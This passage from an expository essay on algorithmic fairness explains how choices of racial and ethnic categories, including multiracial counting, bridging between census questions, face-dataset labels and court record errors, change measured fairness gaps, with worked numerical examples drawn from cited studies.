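The last rule comes from civil rights enforcement. In its guidance, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2000) told agencies to assign people who are white and one minority race to the minority race. For someone with two or more minority races, an agency responding to a complaint would use the race that the person said the discrimination was based on. An agency looking for a pattern of discrimination would try each possible assignment.

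The table applies the rules to the 2020 counts, in millions of people, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021). The minority-assignment column adds only people who reported white and the race in that row, because the rule does not assign other combinations to a single race.

| Race | Drop or pool | Assign to minority | Count in each |
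|---|---|---|---|
| White | 204.3 | 204.3 | 235.4 |
| Black or African American | 41.1 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Asian | 19.9 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 3.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 |

Dropping multiracial people removes 33.8 million people, about a tenth of the population. It removes only 12 per cent of people who reported being Black, but 61 per cent of those who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native and more than half of Pacific Islanders.

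Pooling puts all 33.8 million multiracial people in one group. Of these, 19.3 million reported white and "Some Other Race", 4 million reported white and American Indian, and 3.1 million reported white and Black. About 20.3 million of the 33.8 million were Hispanic, so a researcher who first puts all Hispanic people in one group, as the EEO-1 form does, is left with a multiracial group of 13.5 million.

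Counting people in every group they chose makes the group totals exceed the population by about 36 million. It also means the same person's result contributes to two groups' rates, which usually brings those rates closer together. The minority rule avoids double counting, but the guidance doesn't mention "Some Other Race", so it is unclear how the rule classifies the largest multiracial group.

To see the effect on a fairness test, suppose an algorithm has a true positive rate of 80 per cent for white people, 60 per cent for people who are only American Indian, and 80 per cent for people who are both. If the people who qualify are distributed like the population, dropping multiracial people gives a gap of 20 points. Assigning them to the minority group raises the American Indian rate to

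(3.7 × 60% + 4.0 × 80%) / 7.7 = 70%

and halves the gap, although the algorithm hasn't changed. Neither figure is wrong. The first describes people who report only one race, and the second a larger group that may face different treatment.

The rule for counting multiracial people can even reverse a trend. According to the NYC Population Division's *New York City’s Burgeoning Multiracial Population*, the number of New Yorkers who were only white fell by 3,000 between 2010 and 2020, but the white population rose by more than 100,000 when multiracial people were included. Including them also reduced the fall in the Black population from 84,400 to 9,300.

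Some people counted as multiracial in the 2020 census may not see themselves that way. Starr and Pao (2024) object that the Census Bureau's software recoded people as multiracial if they ticked a single race but wrote in an origin that the Bureau didn't place within it. Someone who ticked "White" and wrote "Mexican" could become white and "Some Other Race". The multiracial share of the population rose from 3.4 per cent in 2019 to 10.2 per cent in the census, a jump that Princeton SPIA's *The Multiracial Complication* calls a "statistical illusion".

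The Bureau attributes the change largely to better questions and coding, and thinks the new figures are more accurate. Starr and Pao have the stronger argument if the aim is to record how people identify, because an origin isn't the same as a racial identity. Fairness researchers can't compare the multiracial group in 2020 data with the one in earlier data, even though the label is the same.

### What a gap between groups means

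Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictions usually give different error rates when groups differ in their circumstances. A hidden gap therefore doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is unfair.

Suppose a hospital's algorithm estimates every patient's risk correctly, and the hospital flags every patient whose risk is above 50 per cent. Each patient in the invented groups below has a risk of either 80 or 20 per cent.

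| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with 80% risk, all flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Patients with 20% risk, none flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Patients who become seriously ill | 80 + 20 = 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Flagged among those who become ill | 80 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 57% |

The gap is 23 points, even though the algorithm estimates everyone's risk correctly and the hospital treats patients with the same risk alike. It arises because a larger share of the second group's illness occurs among low-risk patients. To close it, the hospital would have to flag some low-risk patients in the second group or stop flagging some high-risk patients in the first.

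Pfohl and colleagues suggest a further comparison for such cases:

T = the group's result − the result for the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group

In the example, a quarter of the second group is at high risk. If the hospital reweights all its patients so that a quarter of them are at high risk, the overall true positive rate is also 57 per cent and T is 0, which means the different mix of patients explains the whole gap.

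A researcher can reweight by people's features, their outcomes or their risk scores, and the right choice depends on why the groups differ. Reweighting by features explains a gap when the same features imply the same risk in every group. When they don't, some of the gap usually remains, and the algorithm may predict better if it uses group membership. Pfohl and colleagues found both in American census data. Differences in features explained much of the racial variation in predicting income, but generally not in predicting who had public health insurance, where adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group.

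The differences in error rates in the Boston results seem to have more than one cause. Some follow from how often each group was admitted, and a perfect model might show them too. But Movva and colleagues found that within each of the four coarse groups, the same features predicted admission, and death or intensive care, differently for different granular groups. A different mix of patients can't explain that, so the scores probably fit some granular groups worse than others.

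The reweighted comparison has a serious limitation. If an algorithm ignores race and the same features imply the same risk in every group, T will be 0 even when the algorithm is bad. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the reweighted comparison alongside the ordinary comparison of groups.

Their argument also assumes that the records are accurate and representative, and that accurate prediction is the right goal. If doctors admitted Brazilians less often because they underestimated how ill they were, the admission records would understate Brazilians' need for care. A model could then predict admissions perfectly while repeating the doctors' mistake, and reweighting the same records would not reveal it.

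## Whether results carry over from one set of categories to another

People who use a study often need results for racial groups that it doesn't report. A hospital in Los Angeles may want to know how well a risk score works for Filipino patients when the only published test gives a single figure for Asians. Without the original records, the hospital can't repeat the test with its own categories, so it has to work out what the published figure implies about Filipino patients.

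*Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. In the paper, y is the outcome, w is a person's category in the research and x is the category the user needs. The research supplies P(y | w), the outcome rate in each research category, but the user wants P(y | x). The main example is a doctor estimating a patient's risk of disease, but y could also be an algorithm's decision or error.

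They assume that the user's population has the same makeup as the one studied. In practice it often doesn't, so a result from Boston might not hold in Los Angeles even with identical categories. They also don't treat either w or x as a person's true race, and the problem they describe would remain even if everyone filled in every form correctly.

### Merging and splitting groups

The easy case is the one where the user's categories merge those of the research. The answer is then the same weighted average as for any merged group:

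P(y | x) = Σ P(y | w) × P(w | x)

Besides the published rates, this requires only the size of each group, which researchers can easily publish.

The hard case is the reverse, where the research has merged groups that the user needs to separate. Let P be the published rate for the merged group, q the share of its members who belong to the subgroup of interest, r the subgroup's rate and s the rate for everyone else in the merged group. Then

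P = q × r + (1 − q) × s

and therefore

r = [P − (1 − q) × s] / q

The user knows P and perhaps q, but not s. If the outcome is yes or no, s must be between 0 and 1. Setting s to 0 gives the highest possible r, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest. Since r must also be between 0 and 1, the result is

max(0, [P − (1 − q)] / q) ≤ r ≤ min(1, P / q)

Venkataramani and colleagues apply this to diabetes among 25,500 Asian adults in a national health survey. The pooled rate was 0.0898, and 22.84 per cent of the group were Chinese. The lower limit for Chinese respondents is 0, because (0.0898 − 0.7716) / 0.2284 is negative. The upper limit is 0.0898 / 0.2284 = 0.3932. The rate among Chinese respondents could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 39 per cent, if only the pooled rate and the group sizes are known.

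Asian Indians were 22.08 per cent of the group, so their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0898 / 0.2208 = 0.4067. The survey recorded these subgroups, so the team could check the actual rates, which were 0.0638 for Chinese respondents and 0.1118 for Asian Indians, adjusted for age and sex. The Asian Indian rate was about 75 per cent higher, but one could not tell from the pooled figure which group was worse off.

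The same formula applies to error rates. In the training-programme example, the algorithm had a true positive rate of 80 per cent for non-white people, 60 per cent of whom were Black. From those two figures alone, a reader could infer only that the rate for Black people was between 67 and 100 per cent. The rate for white people was also 80 per cent, so the rate for Black people could have been anywhere from 13 points lower to 20 points higher. It was actually 10 points lower.

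Results for a merged group carry over much better to a subgroup that makes up most of it than to a small one. Suppose an algorithm approves half of the applicants who count as white under the 1997 standard, and 3 per cent of them would count as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 standard. The approval rate for the remaining white applicants must be between about 48.5 and 51.5 per cent, but the rate for the Middle Eastern and North African applicants could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The old results are still useful for white people under the new standard, but they contain almost no information about Middle Eastern and North African people.

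A user can narrow the range by assuming that the subgroups don't differ too much. For example, a doctor might assume that every Asian subgroup has a diabetes rate between 5 and 15 per cent. But the pooled rate would still be consistent with Asian Indians having three times the Chinese rate, or a third of it. A stronger assumption would narrow the range further, but the doctor would need a reason to believe it.

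### The old and new American questions

The old and new American questions are harder to compare, because neither set of categories can be formed by merging categories from the other. People can move between groups in both directions when the form changes.

In October 2025, Venkataramani and colleagues put the new single question to 955 American adults under retirement age. The respondents belonged to a YouGov panel that asks its members the old pair of questions every year, and all had last answered them at least three months earlier. After the team sorted both sets of answers into six comparable groups, 12 per cent of respondents were in different groups under the two versions.

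Most of the white and Black respondents stayed where they were, but many others did not:

| Group under the new question | People | In the same group under the old questions |
|---|---|---|
| White | 598 | 578 (97%) |
| Black | 104 | 94 (90%) |
| Hispanic | 154 | 110 (71%) |
| Asian | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Native | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Mixed or other | 29 | 20 (69%) |

Under the new question, 154 people counted as Hispanic, compared with 112 under the old questions. Of the 154, 44 had been in another group before, mostly "mixed or other" or white. Two people moved from Hispanic to white.

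The numbers for the smaller groups are too low to be reliable. Some people may also have answered differently because months had passed, so the survey can't show how much of the movement the new wording caused. It doesn't measure the effect of the Middle Eastern or North African category either, because the team put people who chose it under "mixed or other".

The team then used the old data to work out the possible range of diabetes rates among the 154 people in the new Hispanic group. Of the 112 people in the old group, 16 had diabetes. Since only two of the 112 left, between 14 and 16 of the 110 who stayed must have had it. Among the 44 newcomers, anywhere from 0 to 44 could have had it. The rate for the new group was therefore between 14/154 and 60/154, or 9 to 39 per cent. The actual figure was 21 people, or 13.6 per cent.

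A change of form could affect a fairness audit in the same way. Suppose a lender's algorithm approved 50 per cent of the people in the old Hispanic group and 70 per cent of the 44 newcomers. If the lender adopted the new question but kept the same algorithm, the Hispanic approval rate would rise from 50 to about 56 per cent. An auditor comparing the two years might conclude that the algorithm had become fairer.

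### Bridging

Government statisticians use the term "bridging" for converting statistics from one official classification to another. They needed it after 1997 because answers that listed several races did not fit the single categories of the 1977 standard.

NCES's *Managing an Identity Crisis* (2008), a guide for schools and education agencies, lists the methods that federal statisticians studied. The table applies most of them to 100 invented people who ticked both Black and white. It assumes that the area has more white than Black residents and that, in a separate survey, 60 per cent of people with this combination chose Black when asked for one main race.

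| Method | Counted as Black | Counted as white |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | 100 | 0 |
| Largest group other than white | 100 | 0 |
| Largest group | 0 | 100 |
| Plurality (the race most such people chose in the survey) | 100 | 0 |
| Equal fractions | 50 | 50 |
| Survey fractions | 60 | 40 |
| All-inclusive | 100 | 100 |

The National Center for Health Statistics used bridging to publish population estimates for many years. CU Anschutz's *Bridged Race Population Estimates* describes one set of files, which convert the 31 possible race answers in the 2010 census into the four races of the 1977 standard. The conversion let researchers calculate rates for the same groups before and after the categories changed.

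Bridging works best for estimating the size of a group. NCES considers it adequate for tracking the racial makeup of a school's students or staff over time, but warns that civil rights data on what happens to individual students may need different rules.

Venkataramani's survey shows why outcomes are harder to carry over. The team knew exactly how many of the 955 people moved between each pair of groups, which is more than a bridging method can usually provide, and still had a range of 9 to 39 per cent. To get a single figure, an analyst has to add an assumption about the outcomes, such as that the 44 newcomers had the same diabetes rate as everyone else who was non-Hispanic under the old questions. That kind of assumption may be roughly true for diabetes and quite wrong for loan approvals.

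The most reliable solution is to ask the same people both questions for a while and record the outcome as well. The analyst can then calculate the rate for any group under either version. Venkataramani and colleagues could give the actual figure of 13.6 per cent only because they had done this. The results can also help convert older data, as long as the relationship between the two sets of answers and the outcome hasn't changed.

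Asking both questions costs money and lengthens forms, and a small sample gives only a rough answer. With 154 Hispanic respondents, the margin of error on the diabetes rate is about 5 percentage points. A company that changed its application form could ask a random sample of applicants both questions, but the sample would have to be fairly large to measure differences among small groups.

OMB's *data tools* for the 2024 standard include a first, basic bridging program that federal agencies and the public can use. Agencies may use their own data instead. The statisticians who developed the program expect to produce better methods once agencies have collected more data under the new standard, which could take a while because of delays to the standard.

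### Face datasets with the same four labels

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether datasets with the same racial labels apply them in the same way. They used four photo datasets that researchers use to check face-analysis software for bias: BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW. All four have versions of the labels Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, which the datasets' creators or annotators generally assigned based on people's appearance.

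Because Khan and Fu couldn't ask the original annotators to relabel every dataset, they trained a classifier on each dataset to predict its racial labels, assuming it would learn the annotators' rules. They then tested each classifier on new faces from its own dataset and on the other three datasets.

The classifiers were accurate about 81 to 93 per cent of the time on their own datasets, but only 72 to 81 per cent on the others. The BFW classifier's accuracy fell the most, from 90 to 72 per cent. It matched FairFace's labels only 64 per cent of the time.

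This could mean that the annotators had different ideas of race, or just that the datasets contained different kinds of faces. To find out, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset generally agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, even though each had only a third of the data.

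Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting rules for assigning race. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully rule out that the datasets disagree because they have different sources and a different mix of people. Three parts of one dataset share both of these as well as the same rules, and the extra agreement was fairly small.

They also measured agreement among the four main classifiers with a score on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Scores differed much more between smaller collections of photographs of particular ethnic groups: 0.96 for Koreans and 0.47 for Filipinos, and 0.89 for Gambians and 0.58 for Ethiopians. These collections had only 27 to 49 faces each, so the exact scores are uncertain.

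Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, perhaps because many photographs come from the United States, where most people of African descent have West or Central African ancestry. If so, a face recogniser could have a low error rate for "Black" people in all four datasets and still work badly for Ethiopians. However, the experiment measured only agreement about labels, not how much the results of a fairness test would change between datasets.

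### Race in court and prison records

Records from American courts and prisons have a similar problem, and here researchers can compare the labels with what people say about themselves. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, linked such records from 2000 to 2019 to Census Bureau data, which came mostly from people's own answers or those of their relatives. The team excluded census forms from prisons and other group housing because staff might have filled them in.

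The two sources agreed for 83 per cent of criminal defendants and 90 per cent of prisoners, but agreement was far lower for some groups. The table shows the share of each group in the Census Bureau data that courts and prisons recorded under the same label.

| Group in the Census Bureau data | Courts | Prisons |
|---|---|---|
| White | Over 94% | Over 94% |
| Black | Over 96% | Over 96% |
| Hispanic | 15–16% | 67% |
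| American Indian or Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Just over 25% | Just over 25% |

When an agency recorded someone as Hispanic, the Census Bureau data matched more than 94 per cent of the time. But courts rarely used the label, recording most Hispanic defendants as white and many of the others as Black.

Part of the reason is that agencies use different lists of categories. Of 23 state prison systems, six had no Hispanic category and five had none for American Indians. The way records pass between agencies also matters. In interviews, people who had managed such records said that a defendant's race usually comes from the arresting officer's report. Court staff have little reason to correct it, because they aren't supposed to use race in their decisions and a correction means extra paperwork. Prisons take more care because they consider gang conflict, which often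 follows racial lines, when assigning housing.

Errors in linking the records are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The same linked records agreed on people's sex at least 98 per cent of the time. Records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also agreed more closely with the Census Bureau's race data than the court records did.

Mislabelling of this kind can shrink a racial gap. Suppose an algorithm has a false positive rate of 20 per cent for 1,000 white defendants and 30 per cent for 500 Hispanic defendants. If the court records 15 per cent of the Hispanic defendants correctly and the rest as white, the "white" group has 1,425 people and a false positive rate of

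(1,000 × 20% + 425 × 30%) / 1,425 = 23%

The measured gap is then 7 points instead of 10, assuming that the correctly labelled Hispanic defendants are typical.

This may affect COMPAS too. Finlay and colleagues found that Florida's courts and prisons recorded only a minority of Hispanic people as Hispanic. The COMPAS file comes from a Florida county where about a quarter of residents were Hispanic, but only 9 per cent of the people in the file are labelled Hispanic. Defendants needn't resemble the county's population, and the sheriff's office may have kept better records than the courts. Still, the "Caucasian" group in many fairness papers quite possibly includes a good number of Hispanic people.

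Finlay and colleagues used their comparison to re-estimate how many people of each race are in prison. They calculated what share of the prisoners with each recorded label belonged to each group in the Census Bureau data, then applied those shares to the national totals. In 2019, for example, they moved 8 per cent of prisoners recorded as white to the Hispanic group. This method bridges two ways of assigning race rather than two lists of labels, and it assumes that the states in their data resemble the rest of the country.

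For 2018, they estimate that there were about 516,000 white and 541,000 Black prisoners, which is 20 and 17 per cent more than the official figures from the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. From 2010 onwards, their estimates of the imprisonment rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives were on average 46 per cent higher than the bureau's.

Much of the difference comes from the treatment of multiracial prisoners, so the official figures aren't simply wrong. The Bureau adjusts its totals to match surveys of prisoners, and 11.3 per cent of state prisoners described themselves as multiracial in the 2016 survey. In the linked data, fewer than 1 per cent were multiracial or of some other race, partly because Finlay and colleagues used several sources to assign each person a single race. They defend their figures by pointing out that the Bureau's would imply an imprisonment rate for multiracial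 people more than three times the Black rate. That seems implausible, because multiracial adults are not poorer or less educated than Black adults on average. But a reader who wants to know how prisoners describe themselves has some reason to prefer the survey.

### Whether the fairest model stays the fairest

Researchers often use fairness tests to choose between models. A test would still be useful for this if the same model was fairest under every set of categories, even if the size of the gap between groups changed. Simson and colleagues examined this with the Bank dataset, which records a Portuguese bank's sales calls and is used to predict which customers will open a long-term deposit.

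The experiment did not involve race. Nine papers had used the dataset with age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. Those that used age had divided it into two groups in three different ways, one of which compared people between 25 and 60 with everyone else. The papers also used two versions of the data. In total, they used seven combinations of attribute, age grouping and data version.

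Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each combination and averaged the results over 10 random splits of the data. They ranked the models by predictive performance and by fairness, which they measured as the largest gap in true positive rates. Then they calculated the correlation between the rankings from different combinations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

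The performance rankings had an average correlation of 0.747, so the best models under one combination were usually among the best under another. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second least fair under another. The fairness rankings were also unstable when the team repeated the experiment with algorithms designed to be fair.

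This is good evidence that a researcher can't pick the fairest model on Bank without first deciding how to prepare the data, but it is weaker evidence about race. Some of the comparisons switch from age to marital status, and there is little reason to expect a model that treats age groups alike to do the same for married and single people. Changing the age cut-offs is the closest parallel to changing a racial schema, but the average of 0.04 mixes those comparisons with the others.

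Chance probably also plays a part. True positive rates depend only on the small share of customers who opened a deposit. When Simson and colleagues ranked the models by gaps in selection rates, which use every customer, the rankings were more stable.

It is easy to construct a case where a racial schema reverses the ranking. Suppose equal numbers of Black and Asian people qualify for a loan, and two models have these true positive rates:

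| Model | White | Black | Asian | Black/white gap | White/non-white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 70% | 90% | 10 points | 0 |
| Second | 80% | 75% | 75% | 5 points | 5 points |

The second model is fairer in a Black/white test, but the first is fairer in a white/non-white test. The Bank experiment doesn't show how often the ranking of real models changes in this way. To find out, a researcher could train a set of models on COMPAS, keep them fixed, and rank them by fairness under each of the eight ways of handling race that Simson and colleagues found in published papers.
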